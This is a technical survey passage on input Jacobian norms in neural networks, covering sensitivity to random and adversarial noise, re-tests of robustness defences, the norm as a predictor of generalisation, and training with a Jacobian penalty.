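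The stable rank also shows whether a lower Frobenius norm reduces the worst-case change. Suppose the Jacobian has one singular value of 10 and nine of 3, and training reduces the nine smaller ones to zero. The Frobenius norm falls by 26%, from 13.5 to 10, and the effect of random noise falls with it. The spectral norm is still 10, so an adversary can move the logits as far as before.

The decision between two classes depends only on the gap, which is a single output, so its stable rank is 1 and the full factor of √d applies. In the example with m = 2 and ‖g‖ = 4, the nearest input with a different answer is m/‖g‖ = 0.5 away. In 3,072 dimensions, noise with σ = 0.25 has a typical length of 13.9, almost 28 times that distance, yet it flips the answer only 2.3% of the time. Flips are rare because nearly all of the noise is at right angles to g, and its component along g has a standard deviation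 of only 0.25.

The distance m/‖g‖ is only an estimate, because the slope can change on the way to the boundary. Abduweili and Liu (2024), in *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity*, give a guaranteed lower bound on the distance of m/(√2 · L), where L is the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest spectral norm of J over all inputs. They estimate L from the Jacobian's largest singular value, but the value at a single input may be smaller than L. For the two-unit network at x = (2, −0.5), the linear estimate is 2, the true distance is 0.6, and the guaranteed bound, with L = 14.2, is 0.1.

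*Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks* (Wu and Li, 2024) shows that, to first order, an input change of length ε raises the cross-entropy loss by at most ε/2 + ε‖J‖_F². This bound connects the squared Frobenius norm with worst-case inputs, but it is loose. In the two-class example with ε = 0.5, the bound is 4.25, while the first-order increase is 0.24 and the true increase is 0.57. Wu and Li acknowledge that a penalty of this size may be too strong, and they add an adjustable factor for training.

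### How well trained networks follow the linear rule

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extend the √d relation to networks with slightly curved decision boundaries. They also study an adversary restricted to a random k-dimensional subspace, a case between random noise and an unrestricted adversary. The smallest change that flips the network's answer is then about √(d/k) times the smallest one in the full input space. If k is 1% of d, the change is only about ten times as large, which may still be hard to see in an image.

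They tested this on four image classifiers with 1,000 images each. At k = d/100, the average length was between 1.04 and 1.10 times the prediction. All their measurements used k well above 1, and the theory is least precise at k = 1, the purely random case. Even in an exactly linear two-class network, the distance to the boundary along a random line varies widely, with a median of about 1.5√d times the minimum distance. The theorem's condition is also strict, requiring the boundary's radius of curvature to be at least 15,000 times the distance to the boundary when k = 1 and d = 3,072. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, extended the analysis to sparse noise, rounding noise and correlated Gaussian noise, and found that their bounds accurately predicted the robustness of image classifiers.

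Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used the flip formula in reverse to calculate the distance from an input to the nearest error. If a fraction μ of the input's noisy copies are misclassified and the boundary is flat, that distance is −σΦ⁻¹(μ). An error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 implies an error only 0.23 away, although the noise vectors have a typical length of 5.5 in 3,072 dimensions.

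One study measured the noise level that gave a 1% error rate on each image for several CIFAR10 and ImageNet classifiers, then searched for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the distance predicted from the noise level. The largest departure was for an adversarially trained network, whose nearest errors were further away than predicted. A search can miss closer errors, so the distances it finds are upper limits on the true distances.

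An error with a different wrong label can also be closer than the distance the rule predicts. For one ImageNet photograph at σ = 0.08, 0.1% of noisy copies were labeled "miniature poodle". The rule predicts a distance of 0.246 to the nearest such error, and a search found one at 0.189. A search for any wrong label found an error at 0.024.

Ford and colleagues also use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which requires no assumption about the network. If a fraction μ of noisy copies are errors, with μ below one half, then half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A flat boundary gives the largest possible median distance. The five networks they tested were already close to this limit, so errors could not be much further from the noisy images unless the networks made fewer errors in noise. The limit does not apply to distances from the clean image. For example, adversarial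 training made an MNIST network more resistant to small worst-case changes without improving its performance in noise.

### What one average hides

The chance of a flip rises steeply with the slope, so a few sensitive inputs can cause nearly all the errors. Suppose 100 inputs each have a margin of 2, and ‖g‖ is 1 at 99 of them and 20 at the last. The root mean square of ‖g‖ is 2.2, and using it in the formula at σ = 0.25 gives a 0.017% chance of a flip. The true average is 0.34%, twenty times higher. Almost all of that comes from the last input, which flips 34% of the time.

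Sensitivity to noise can differ between classes, so an average over all of them can hide a weakness in one. Han and colleagues found that noise changed their CIFAR10 classifier's answers much less often for frogs than for aeroplanes. The most vulnerable images tended to have neutral colours and an object that resembled its background. A small network trained to tell robust images from vulnerable ones was right 92% of the time, so much of the vulnerability depends on visible features.

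The average norm also discards direction, which the averaged matrix E[JᵀJ] from the previous section keeps. If every input receives noise with covariance Σ, the mean squared output change is

tr(Σ · E[JᵀJ]),

so one matrix gives the first-order effect of every kind of noise, including correlated noise.

Jeong and colleagues use this matrix to decide which directions of a compressed image code need the most protection from noise. Compared with equal protection, their method improved the average quality of images decoded from noisy codes in all five set-ups they tested, and it did not change images decoded from clean codes. They also show that the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest is a poor guide to the possible gain. The best allocation lowers the predicted error by only about 1% with 127 eigenvalues of 408 and one of 1, but by almost 30% with 64 eigenvalues of 20 and 64 of 1.

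The averaged matrix still loses differences between inputs. Suppose the Jacobian is [2, 0] at one input and [0, 2] at another. The average of JᵀJ is then [[2, 0], [0, 2]], which gives a squared stretch of 2 in every direction, although the largest squared stretch at each input is 4. The largest eigenvalue of the average measures the worst case when the same direction is used for all inputs, so an adversary who adapts the direction to each input can change the output more. The full matrix is also hard to store, since it has about 23 billion entries for an image with 150,528 numbers.

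### The Fisher-information measure

*Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* combines direction with the network's confidence. It measures the change in the predicted probabilities by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For a small input change δ, the divergence is about

½ δᵀFδ, with F = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J.

F is the Fisher information matrix that Shu and Zhu also used. The 2026 measure averages the largest eigenvalue of F over a dataset, so it measures sensitivity in the worst direction at each input. For isotropic noise, the trace matters instead, because the average divergence is about ½σ² tr F.

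With two classes, the largest eigenvalue is p(1 − p)‖g‖². For m = 2 and ‖g‖ = 4, p is 0.88 and the eigenvalue is 1.68. The paper's upper bound on the eigenvalue is the largest p_k(1 − p_k) times ‖J‖₂². In this example the bound is 0.105 × 8 = 0.84, half the true value, so it is wrong. Doubling it gives a correct bound.

The paper reports a strong correlation between its measure and adversarial vulnerability on CIFAR, ImageNet and medical images. But the measure depends on the scale of the logits. Multiplying both logits in the example by 10 leaves every decision the same, yet the eigenvalue falls from 1.68 to 0.0000033 because p is almost 1. The paper's alternative score averages the reciprocal of the eigenvalue. This makes the problem worse, because a few very confident inputs can dominate the average. Comparisons between networks are more convincing if the networks have similar confidence.

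### Flat spots and re-tests of defences

Very confident predictions also make tests of adversarial robustness unreliable. Many of these tests follow the gradient of the loss, which is nearly zero when the correct class has a probability close to 1. Computer arithmetic may round it to exactly zero. The test then finds no misclassified input even when one is close to the original.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes a CIFAR10 network that classified 81.3% of clean images correctly. Its accuracy fell only to 79.7% under a test based on the loss gradient, but to 40.2% under a set of four different tests. Dividing the network's logits by a constant changed none of its decisions but made a loss-gradient test much more accurate.

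A network's logits can also be flat. If a defence rounds each pixel to a few grey levels before classifying the image, the output is constant except for jumps at the rounding thresholds. The Jacobian is therefore zero at almost every input, whatever the network does afterwards. Ford and colleagues tested this defence and several others that also obstruct gradients, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, so testing a network on noisy inputs is a simple way to detect a misleadingly small gradient.

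Croce and Hein combined their four tests into a standard suite, AutoAttack, which counts an image as safe only if it withstands all four. They applied it to 49 networks without random components. For 48 of them, accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported, and for 13 it was more than ten percentage points lower. The table gives four of their CIFAR10 results, with each pixel changed by at most 8/255 of its range.

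| Training method | Clean accuracy | Reported accuracy under attack | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian shaped to resemble an image | 93.8% | 15.5% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial training | 87.1% | 47.0% | 44.0% |
| Local linearity penalty | 86.3% | 52.8% | 52.8% |
| Curvature penalty | 83.1% | 41.4% | 38.5% |

The method in the top row comes from *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness* (2019), in which Chan and co-authors proposed that input Jacobians that look like natural images make a network more robust. Almost none of that robustness remained in the re-test. The network's accuracy ranged from 0.5% to 71% across the individual tests, so a single weak test could have made it look robust.

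This method aims to change what the Jacobian looks like, not to lower its norm, so its failure is not direct evidence against lowering the norm. The two penalties that held up better both discourage the slope from changing near the training images, and a gradient at one input is informative about nearby inputs only when the slope changes little between them. Croce and Hein's main results include no network trained with the plain Frobenius penalty of Hoffman and colleagues, who report that it improves resistance to both random and adversarial changes.

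### Sampling the errors directly

Adding random noise to an input and counting the errors avoids the linear approximation. *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples* (2020) uses samples to certify robustness, and argues that random uncertainty is often more realistic than an adversary. If none of 3,000 independent noisy copies of an input changes the network's answer, the chance that noise changes the answer at that input is below 0.1%, with 95% confidence.

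Levene and Harris apply sampling to a whole test set. At each noise level, they estimate a bound that the network's error will stay below in 95% of noise draws, and divide it by the error on clean inputs. For classifiers, the error is half the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, so it includes mistakes the network already makes on clean inputs, which the Jacobian norm leaves out. The bound applies to the average error over the test set, so the error on an individual image can be much higher.

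For an MNIST classifier with 97.9% accuracy, the bound reached twice the clean error at σ ≈ 0.15, in units of each pixel's standard deviation. When each pixel had a one-in-four chance of receiving noise, the bound reached that level at σ ≈ 0.46. This noise has a quarter of the average variance, so a first-order calculation would give about 0.31. Some of the difference may come from the smooth curve that Levene and Harris fitted to their results. With noise on every pixel, the curve gives a ratio of bound to clean error of 0.63 at zero noise, where the true ratio is 1.

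Levene and Harris also rank five datasets by an index that compares the shapes of these curves but not their heights. A network that predicts cancer death rates from the calendar year ranks as the most robust and the MNIST classifier as the least. But the cancer network's error bound doubles at σ = 0.055, a lower noise level than for any of the others, and levels off at about 240 times the clean error. The noise level at which the error doubles is more useful than the index for deciding how much noise a network can tolerate.

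## Comparing networks by their Jacobian norm

Two networks can fit the same training images perfectly and still differ in accuracy on new ones. The difference between training and test accuracy is the generalisation gap, and several groups have looked for a way to predict it with a number computed from the trained network. The Jacobian norm is one candidate, based on the idea that a network whose output changes little under small input changes has probably learned a simpler function, and that simpler functions work better on new data.

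### The norm before training

An untrained network's Jacobian norm depends on its random initial weights. For ReLU networks, we can calculate its average. Let the network have L hidden layers, with n_l units in layer l and n₀ = d inputs, and let all biases start at zero. The initial weights are independent and distributed symmetrically around zero. Their variance is c / fan-in in the hidden layers and 1 / fan-in in the last layer, which produces the C logits, where the fan-in is the number of inputs each unit receives.

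By the chain rule,

J(x) = V D_L W_L … D₂ W₂ D₁ W₁,

where W_l holds the weights of layer l and V those of the last layer. D_l is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one.

We can build this product from the right, starting with the d × d identity matrix, whose squared Frobenius norm is d. Let M be the product just before layer l. Each row w of W_l produces a new row wM, whose squared length averages (c / n_(l−1)) ‖M‖_F². There are n_l such rows, so multiplying by W_l scales the expected squared norm by c · n_l / n_(l−1).

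D_l then deletes the rows of the inactive units. Reversing the sign of w turns an active unit into an inactive one but doesn't change the length of wM. Since w and −w are equally likely, the deletion removes half of the expected squared norm. Each hidden layer therefore contributes a factor of (c/2) · n_l / n_(l−1). The widths cancel from layer to layer, which leaves (c/2)^L · n_L, and the last layer multiplies this by C / n_L:

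E‖J(x)‖_F² = C(c/2)^L.

The average is over the random weights. It is the same at every non-zero input and for every choice of widths.

With C = 10 and L = 10, the expected squared norm is 10 for c = 2, a common choice for ReLU networks, and about 0.01 for c = 1. Dherin and colleagues used roughly c = 1, with 500 units per layer, and found that geometric complexity fell towards zero as they added layers. They suggest that starting this close to zero helps networks find simple solutions.

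However, the logits shrink too. The same steps applied to the output give

E‖f(x)‖² = C(c/2)^L · ‖x‖² / d,

so the ratio of the two averages is d / ‖x‖², whatever the depth and whatever c. The deeper networks are less sensitive only because all their logits are smaller.

Novak and colleagues varied the standard deviation of the starting weights from half to eight times the usual value. In a ReLU network with ten hidden layers, the eightfold setting multiplies the expected squared logit norm before training by 64¹¹, or about 7 × 10¹⁹. A comparison between trained networks may therefore partly reflect how much of the starting scale remains after training.

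### The 2018 survey of image classifiers

Much of the interest in the norm comes from experiments by Novak and colleagues, who averaged the unsquared norm of the probability Jacobian over test images for fully connected networks. In their largest experiment, they trained 335,671 networks on cropped images from CIFAR10 and CIFAR100. They varied the width from 1 to 65,536 units and the depth from 2 to 65 layers, and tried five activation functions and five optimisers.

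They then kept only the networks that fitted the training data, which left 2,160 for CIFAR10, all with 100% training accuracy. This removed networks that did badly on test images only because they had never learned the training images. Among the remaining networks, those with a lower average norm tended to have a smaller generalisation gap. This held on all four image datasets they used.

Other obvious measures predicted generalisation less well than the Jacobian norm. The CIFAR10 network with the best generalisation had about 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest network able to fit the data, so ranking the two by parameter count would have wrongly favoured the smaller one. Its training loss was also many orders of magnitude higher than that of some networks that generalised worse. Counting the borders between linear regions didn't work across networks of different sizes, because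 larger networks have more units that can switch.

One experiment compared the Jacobian norm near the training data with the norm away from it. A 20-layer network was trained on MNIST 128 times, and the norm was measured along ellipses in input space. On an ellipse through three training digits, the norm dropped sharply near each digit and was higher between digits of different classes than between digits of the same class. It stayed roughly constant along random ellipses, which don't pass near any real digit.

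They also compared pairs of networks that differed in one setting:

| Better generalisation | Worse generalisation | Lower norm |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | Random labels | Correct labels |
| Shifted and flipped training images | Original training images only | Shifted and flipped images |
| ReLU units | HardSigmoid units, which level off at 0 and 1 | ReLU units |
| Small batches | All training images in every step | Small batches |

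The random-label result makes sense because a network that memorises random labels has to give different answers to similar images, so its output has to change quickly. The ReLU result is more surprising, since one might expect units with a limited output to make a network less sensitive. Few networks reached 100% training accuracy on the shifted and flipped images, so Novak and colleagues dropped that requirement and checked that test accuracy had improved.

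The norm was less informative about individual images. The test images with the highest norms were mostly misclassified, but the approximate formula shows that the norm is small for the confident mistakes described earlier. Suppose there are ten classes and the norm is measured in units of a typical logit gradient. If the correct class has a probability of 0.01 and the other nine share the rest equally, the norm is about 0.31. If one wrong class has the remaining 0.99, the norm is about 0.02, close to the 0.01 for a correct answer given with 99% confidence.

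Novak and colleagues interpret the correlation as a property of natural images, whose correct label rarely changes when the pixels change slightly. They warn against assuming the same for tasks such as weather forecasting, where a small change in the input may greatly change the correct answer. They also say that their results don't explain why large networks tend to learn less sensitive functions.

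### How training settings affect geometric complexity

*The Geometric Occam's Razor Implicit in Deep Learning* (Dherin, Munn and Barrett, 2021) describes a network with three layers of 300 units trained on ten points. The network could have fit a curve with thousands of bends, but the curve it learned was close to the shortest one through the points. For small slopes, the length of a curve depends on its mean squared slope. With many inputs and outputs, the corresponding quantity is the mean squared Jacobian norm, which came to be called geometric complexity.

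Why would training keep this quantity low when nothing in the loss mentions it? The argument of Dherin and colleagues has three steps. It starts from an earlier result that gradient descent with a learning rate h behaves as if it were minimising a slightly different loss,

loss + (h/4) ‖∇_θ loss‖²,

where ∇_θ is the gradient with respect to the weights and biases. Finite steps therefore favour places where the loss surface is less steep.

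Next, they expand the extra term. For the cross-entropy loss on one example,

‖∇_θ loss‖² = Σ_i (p_i − y_i)² ‖∇_θ f_i‖² + cross terms,

where f_i is logit i, p_i is its probability, and y_i is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If the cross terms are small or positive, training favours small gradients of the logits with respect to the parameters.

The last step goes from parameters to inputs. A small change in the input has the same effect on a layer as a suitable small change in that layer's weights, so the two kinds of gradient are related. For a network with l layers,

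‖J‖_F² ≤ ‖∇_θ f‖_F² / (T₁² + … + T_l²),

T_i² = (1 + ‖h_(i−1)‖²) / (min(d, C) · ‖W_i‖₂² · ‖∇_x h_(i−1)‖₂²),

where h_(i−1) is the input to layer i. If the parameter gradient on the right shrinks faster than the sum of the T_i², the limit on the Jacobian norm shrinks too.

Pressure to reduce the parameter gradient doesn't always reduce the input gradient. In a network with a single linear layer, f(x) = Wx + b, the derivative of a logit with respect to a weight is just an input coordinate. The squared parameter gradient is C(1 + ‖x‖²), which doesn't depend on the weights, so pressure to reduce it cannot shrink W. The inequality becomes ‖W‖_F² ≤ C · min(d, C) · ‖W‖₂², which is true of every matrix. In deeper networks the parameter gradient does depend on the weights, but the inequality alone doesn't show that the input gradient will fall. Dherin and colleagues expected the pressure to reduce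 the input gradient mainly early in training, while the layers' spectral norms are small. The factors (p_i − y_i)² also shrink as the network fits its training data.

The argument is nevertheless testable. The pressure grows with the learning rate and shrinks with the batch size, so high learning rates and small batches should produce low geometric complexity. Dherin and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR10 with learning rates from 0.005 to 0.2. All the networks reached zero training loss, and those trained with higher learning rates had lower complexity and higher test accuracy. Progressively reducing the batch size from 1,024 images to 8 also lowered complexity and raised test accuracy.

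Every run in the batch-size experiment had 100,000 steps, which is 16 passes through the training images with batches of 8 but 2,048 passes with batches of 1,024. Some of the extra complexity with large batches may therefore come from longer training, since logits tend to keep growing when training continues after a network has fitted its data. The learning-rate experiment is better evidence because complexity fell at higher rates, even though a higher rate would normally make the logits grow faster. Both effects also appeared with momentum, but the effect of batch size was unclear with Adam, a widely used optimiser that rescales each parameter's steps.

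Dherin and colleagues also trained ResNet18 networks of many widths. As networks get wider, test loss often falls, rises and then falls again, a pattern known as double descent. Geometric complexity followed a similar curve. Test loss plotted against complexity was roughly U-shaped, so the networks with the lowest complexity did not have the lowest test loss. Very narrow networks can't represent complex enough functions, so for them a low norm is a sign of underfitting.

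A low norm is also not a good sign when it results from wrong labels. When Dherin and colleagues mislabelled up to 25% of the training images, geometric complexity at the point of best test accuracy fell as the share of wrong labels rose. This seems to contradict the random-label test of Novak and colleagues, but the networks in that test had memorised every label. A network at its best test accuracy has probably not yet memorised most of the wrong labels, and conflicting labels may keep its logits small. Mislabelled data usually harms accuracy, so the networks with lower norms were probably less accurate.

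### Noise sensitivity and test loss

*Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity* (Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran, 2020) measures sensitivity without taking derivatives. It adds Gaussian noise to the input, averages the resulting changes over all the logits, and takes the variance of that average. For convolutional networks trained on part of CIFAR10, the logarithm of this variance had a correlation of 0.97 with the logarithm of the test loss. The relation also appeared in networks that predict Boston house prices, which is one of the few tests outside image classification.

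To explain the link between sensitivity and test loss, they split the test error into bias, which remains after averaging over many training runs, and variance, the disagreement between runs. They neglect the bias because training loss is near zero. They then treat the trained weights as independent random numbers, which makes the variance proportional to the noise sensitivity S, much as the squared output and the squared Jacobian norm are proportional at initialisation. The predicted test loss is proportional to the square root of S. They call these approximations crude, but the prediction fit surprisingly well.

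Differences in the scale of the logits may be a simpler explanation for some of that fit. Multiplying all the logits by 10 multiplies S by 100 and the loss on confidently wrong answers by about 10. If the networks differed only in this scale, their test loss would be roughly proportional to the square root of S, even though they were equally accurate. Forouzesh and colleagues acknowledge that rescaling has this effect and suggest calibrating the networks' confidence first. Many of their networks started from weights with a variance of 1 instead of 1 / fan-in. With H units per layer, each hidden layer then multiplies the expected squared norm by H/2, which makes large differences in scale likely. For those networks, even sensitivity measured before training predicted test loss after training.

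Averaging the logits is also a problem, because a change shared by all the logits doesn't affect the predictions. Subtracting the average logit from all the logits of any network would reduce S to zero without changing the test loss. S therefore can't be what causes the loss, and it can be a useful indicator only if the average logit happens to be about as sensitive as the differences between logits.

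The correlations were weaker in a comparison of VGG and ResNet image classifiers with test accuracies of up to 87%. The correlation with test loss was 0.65 for S, 0.41 for the logit Jacobian norm, and only 0.12 for the probability norm that Novak and colleagues used. These architectures are closer to those people use in practice, so the results are significant evidence against the norm as a general predictor. They don't directly contradict the 2018 results, which concerned the gap in accuracy rather than the loss.

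### A perfect fit with a norm of zero

A constant function has a Jacobian norm of zero everywhere. If it is used to classify images from ten equally common classes, it is right on 10% of both training and test images, so its generalisation gap is also zero. A small gap is useful only if training accuracy is high, so the comparisons above mostly use networks that fit their training data.

A function can fit the training set perfectly and have a low Jacobian norm but still generalize poorly. For example, a function could output zero for every logit except very close to a training image, where the logit of that image's label rises smoothly to 10 and stays constant around the image itself. This function classifies every training image correctly, even if the labels are random. If no test image lies that close to a training image, all the test images get identical logits, so test accuracy is no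 better than chance. The Jacobian is still zero at every training and test image.

Karakasis and Sidiropoulos (2026), in *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products*, found a similar effect in practice. Models built from piecewise polynomials can fit their data almost perfectly while the squared Jacobian norm, averaged over the whole input space, is exponentially small. This happens because small regions have tiny volumes in many dimensions. A bump of height 1 in a cube of side s has slopes of roughly 1/s, so with N inputs it adds about s^(N−2) to the average. For s = 0.1 and N = 34, the number of inputs in one of their datasets, that is 10⁻³².

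To fix this, they average the squared norm over small cubes around the training points, which penalizes isolated bumps if the cubes are large enough to include the slopes. The same idea would improve a comparison between networks. Measuring the norm at noisy copies of the images as well as at the originals would show whether a function is flat only at the data.

Networks trained by gradient descent generalise, so they evidently don't end up as collections of isolated bumps, which would not generalise at all. The correlation that Novak and colleagues found therefore depends on the functions that training tends to produce on particular tasks. It may not hold for a different architecture, a different kind of data or a training method designed to lower the norm.

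### What the generalisation bounds assume

Some theorems do connect the Jacobian to generalisation. *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks* uses the distance γ from each training example to the nearest input that the network classifies differently. Divide the input space into cells so small that no two points in a cell are γ apart. A new input that shares a cell and a label with a training example then gets the same, correct answer. The fewer cells it takes to cover the data, the fewer training examples are needed. If the data lie on a smooth k-dimensional surface, with a constant M for its size and shape, the generalisation gap is at most about

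√(log 2 · C · 2^(k+1) · (M/γ)^k / m)

for m training examples and C classes.

As explained earlier, the distance from an input to an error is at least the logit margin divided by √2 times the Jacobian's largest spectral norm along the way. For a given logit margin, a smaller Jacobian near the training data therefore raises the lower bound on γ.

The theorem requires the training and test data to come from the same distribution. It also requires γ to hold for every training example, so one difficult image can ruin the bound for the whole set. Finally, the Jacobian must be small throughout a neighbourhood of each training example, and a small average over the examples doesn't guarantee this.

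The bound also requires an impractical number of training examples. With ten classes, k = 10 and M/γ = 10, it falls below 0.1 only with more than 10¹⁶ examples. Doubling the Jacobian halves the guaranteed distance, which multiplies the required number of examples by 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

Wu and Li prove a bound for training with a Jacobian penalty that contains the average squared Frobenius norm itself. It applies to a first-order substitute for the loss under attack. It also assumes ReLU units and limits on the sizes of the weights, inputs and loss. The part that concerns the ordinary loss includes a complexity term of at least

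15 · √(2r · P · q / n),

where r is a limit on the mean squared norm over the n training examples, P is the number of parameters, and q is the mean squared length of the inputs.

For the MNIST network in Wu and Li's experiment, r is at least 3.1, P is about 109,000, n is 1,000 and q is roughly 88. These values make the term in the bound about 3,700, whereas guessing at random gives a cross-entropy loss of 2.3. Theorems of this type also require choosing the set of candidate functions before seeing the data, but r comes from the training data. Wu and Li suggest taking the largest r over all training sets, which would solve this problem but make the bound even larger.

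A bound can be far too large and still rank networks correctly. These theorems give a reason to expect that a lower norm helps, other things being equal, but experiments are needed to show whether it does in real networks.

### Correlation and cause

A training setting can change both the norm and the generalisation gap without the norm affecting the gap. Training on correct labels, for example, naturally improves test accuracy, and it also lowers the norm. The paired tests of Novak and colleagues can't rule this out, because in each one they change a setting and measure both the norm and the gap. Forouzesh and colleagues express the same reservation about their own correlations.

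Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020), in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, tried to reduce this problem with a contest. They asked entrants to submit a program that takes a trained network and its training data and returns a single number. The numbers were supposed to rank networks by their generalisation gaps. The tasks covered several architectures and datasets of small images, and every network had been trained to nearly 100% accuracy or to a fixed loss.

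The scoring measured how much information an entry's ranking gave about the gaps beyond what settings such as depth or learning rate already gave. Suppose deeper networks have both higher norms and larger gaps, but the norm and the gap are unrelated among networks of equal depth. The norm would correlate with the gap across the whole collection but score badly, because it would add no information once depth is known. This test is stricter than a scatter plot of all the networks together, although an unlisted common cause could still make the score misleading.

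The winners, Natekar and Sharma, based their measures on the quality of a network's internal representations (*Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning*, 2020). *In Search of Probeable Generalization Measures* (2021) describes the top two entries as perturbation and sharpness measures. Their success mildly supports the general idea that stability matters, but it doesn't test the input Jacobian norm. A measure of how a network responds to realistic changes in an image, or to changes in its weights, could predict generalization where the norm doesn't.

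The most direct way to test for cause is to lower the norm on purpose and leave the other settings alone. Wu and Li did this with a five-layer network and only 1,000 MNIST training images:

| Penalty strength | Mean squared Jacobian norm | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,280 | 100% | 89.5% |
| 0.01 | 10.3 | 100% | 93.3% |
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 99.4% | 93.6% |

The first step is good evidence that a penalty can improve generalisation, since training accuracy stayed at 100% while test accuracy rose by 3.8 percentage points. The second step cut the squared norm by another factor of three, but test accuracy rose by only 0.3 points, which is within the sampling error of a test with 10,000 images. Lowering the norm seems to help when it is very high and much less after that.

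Karakasis and Sidiropoulos had mixed results with a Jacobian penalty on six small datasets of measurements, such as radar signals and tumour features, with 150 to 260 training examples each. On four of the six, their best neural network used no penalty. A low norm is also not necessary for good accuracy, since networks trained with dropout had both a high norm and high accuracy in the experiments of Hoffman and colleagues. Even when a penalty helps, the lower norm may not be the cause, because the penalty also changes the scale of the logits and the margins. Munn and colleagues include the margin in their generalisation bound for this reason, and comparisons between networks should include it too.

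When labelled test data are available, measuring test accuracy is simpler and more reliable than predicting it from the norm. The norm is more useful for choosing between networks when labels are scarce. In that case the networks should have the same outputs, input units and test inputs, and similar training losses.

Tests of this kind on large current models are hard to find. Liu and colleagues (2026) studied the stability of single predictions in Llama but did not compare models. Large language models are trained on much of their text only once or a few times and don't fit it perfectly, so the condition that made the 2018 comparison meaningful doesn't hold. One would have to compare models that have reached the same training loss on the same text.

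## Training with a Jacobian penalty

A Jacobian penalty makes the squared norm part of the quantity that training minimises. For a batch of B inputs, the penalised loss is

L + (λ/2) · (1/B) Σ_b ‖J(x_b)‖_F²,

where L is the ordinary loss, J is the logit Jacobian and λ sets the strength of the penalty. To first order, the added term is half the mean squared change that isotropic noise of variance λ would cause in the logits. With λ = 0.01, that means noise with σ = 0.1, in whatever units the network receives its input.

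For a linear network f(x) = Wx + b, the Jacobian is W at every input, so the penalty is (λ/2)‖W‖_F². This is weight decay, which penalises the squared weights. In a deeper network the two penalties differ, because the Jacobian depends on how the layers combine and on which units are active at the training inputs.

### One training step

With the random projections described earlier, Hoffman and colleagues need only a few lines of extra code. One step of training runs as follows.

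1. Run the batch through the network and compute the logits and the ordinary loss.
2. Compute the projected Jacobian v̂ᵀJ for each input, using a random unit vector v̂.
3. Use the squared lengths of these vectors to estimate the batch's mean squared norm.
4. Multiply the estimate by λ/2 and add it to the ordinary loss.
5. Differentiate the total with respect to the weights, and update them.

Step 5 differentiates a derivative, so the software has to record the backward pass in step 2. In PyTorch, the option create_graph=True does this. If the code sets only retain_graph=True, it runs without an error and the reported loss includes the penalty, but the penalty has no effect on the weights.

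A single tanh unit shows what the second differentiation does. Take f(x) = v · tanh(wx) with v = w = x = 1. The slope at x is vw(1 − tanh²(wx)) = 0.42. The gradient of the penalty is 0.18λ for v and −0.09λ for w, so a gradient descent step on the penalty alone lowers v but raises w. Raising w moves the unit towards the flat part of its curve at x = 1 but makes the curve steeper at x = 0. A penalty at the training inputs can therefore work partly by moving the steep parts of the function away from those inputs.

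Hoffman and colleagues derive an exact formula for the penalty's gradient in a fully connected network. Every term in the gradient for the biases contains the second derivative of the activation function. ReLU has no curvature, so this derivative is zero, and the penalty changes the weights but never directly changes the biases.

With one projection per image, the penalty's gradient is noisy but correct on average. On MNIST, with batches of 100, Hoffman and colleagues found almost no difference in test accuracy or final Jacobian norm among one projection, three projections and the exact penalty. Training with one projection took about 1.3 times as long as ordinary training on MNIST, and about twice as long for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR10.

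### Smaller logits and wasted sensitivity

Training can lower the norm without making the network any more robust. Suppose a two-class network has a margin of 10 and a Jacobian norm of 10 at every training image, and training can only multiply all the logits by a factor s. The penalised loss is then log(1 + e^(−10s)) + 50λs². Minimising it over s gives these results:

| λ | Margin | Jacobian norm | Probability of the correct class |
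|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 99.5% |
| 0.01 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 96.6% |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 83.7% |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 59.9% |

The norm and the margin are both 13 times smaller in the last row than in the first. The predictions are the same in both rows, and noise flips the same number of them.

A more useful way to lower the norm is to remove sensitivity that doesn't contribute to the output. Walker and colleagues explain this for ReLU networks without biases, whose output is exactly J(x)x, so only the part of each row of J that points along x affects the output at x. For example, if x = (2, 0) and a row of J is (3, 4), changing the 4 to 0 leaves the output at 6 but reduces the row's squared length from 25 to 9, which cuts the mean squared response to noise by 64%.

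The penalty provides a gradient for removing that 4, which the ordinary loss at x does not. Walker and colleagues prove that, under a limit on the squared norm at each training input, the training loss is lowest when every row of J is a multiple of x. The proof assumes that the network can change its loss on each training input independently of the others. This is plausible for a large network with few training examples, but less plausible for a dense dataset.

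### From double backpropagation to the full Jacobian

Hoffman and colleagues trace the idea to double backpropagation, which Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun introduced in 1991 to improve generalisation. Drucker and LeCun penalised the squared gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For the cross-entropy loss, this gradient is

Jᵀ(p − y),

where p holds the predicted probabilities and y has a 1 for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. The penalty therefore covers one weighted combination of the rows of J. It needs one extra backward pass however many classes there are, and no random vectors.

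The loss-gradient penalty becomes less effective as the network fits its training data, because the weights p − y shrink. With two classes and 99% confidence in the correct class, the squared norm of the loss gradient is only 0.0001‖g‖², where g is the gradient of the logit gap, so even a large g adds almost nothing to the training loss. The full Jacobian penalty doesn't shrink in this way.

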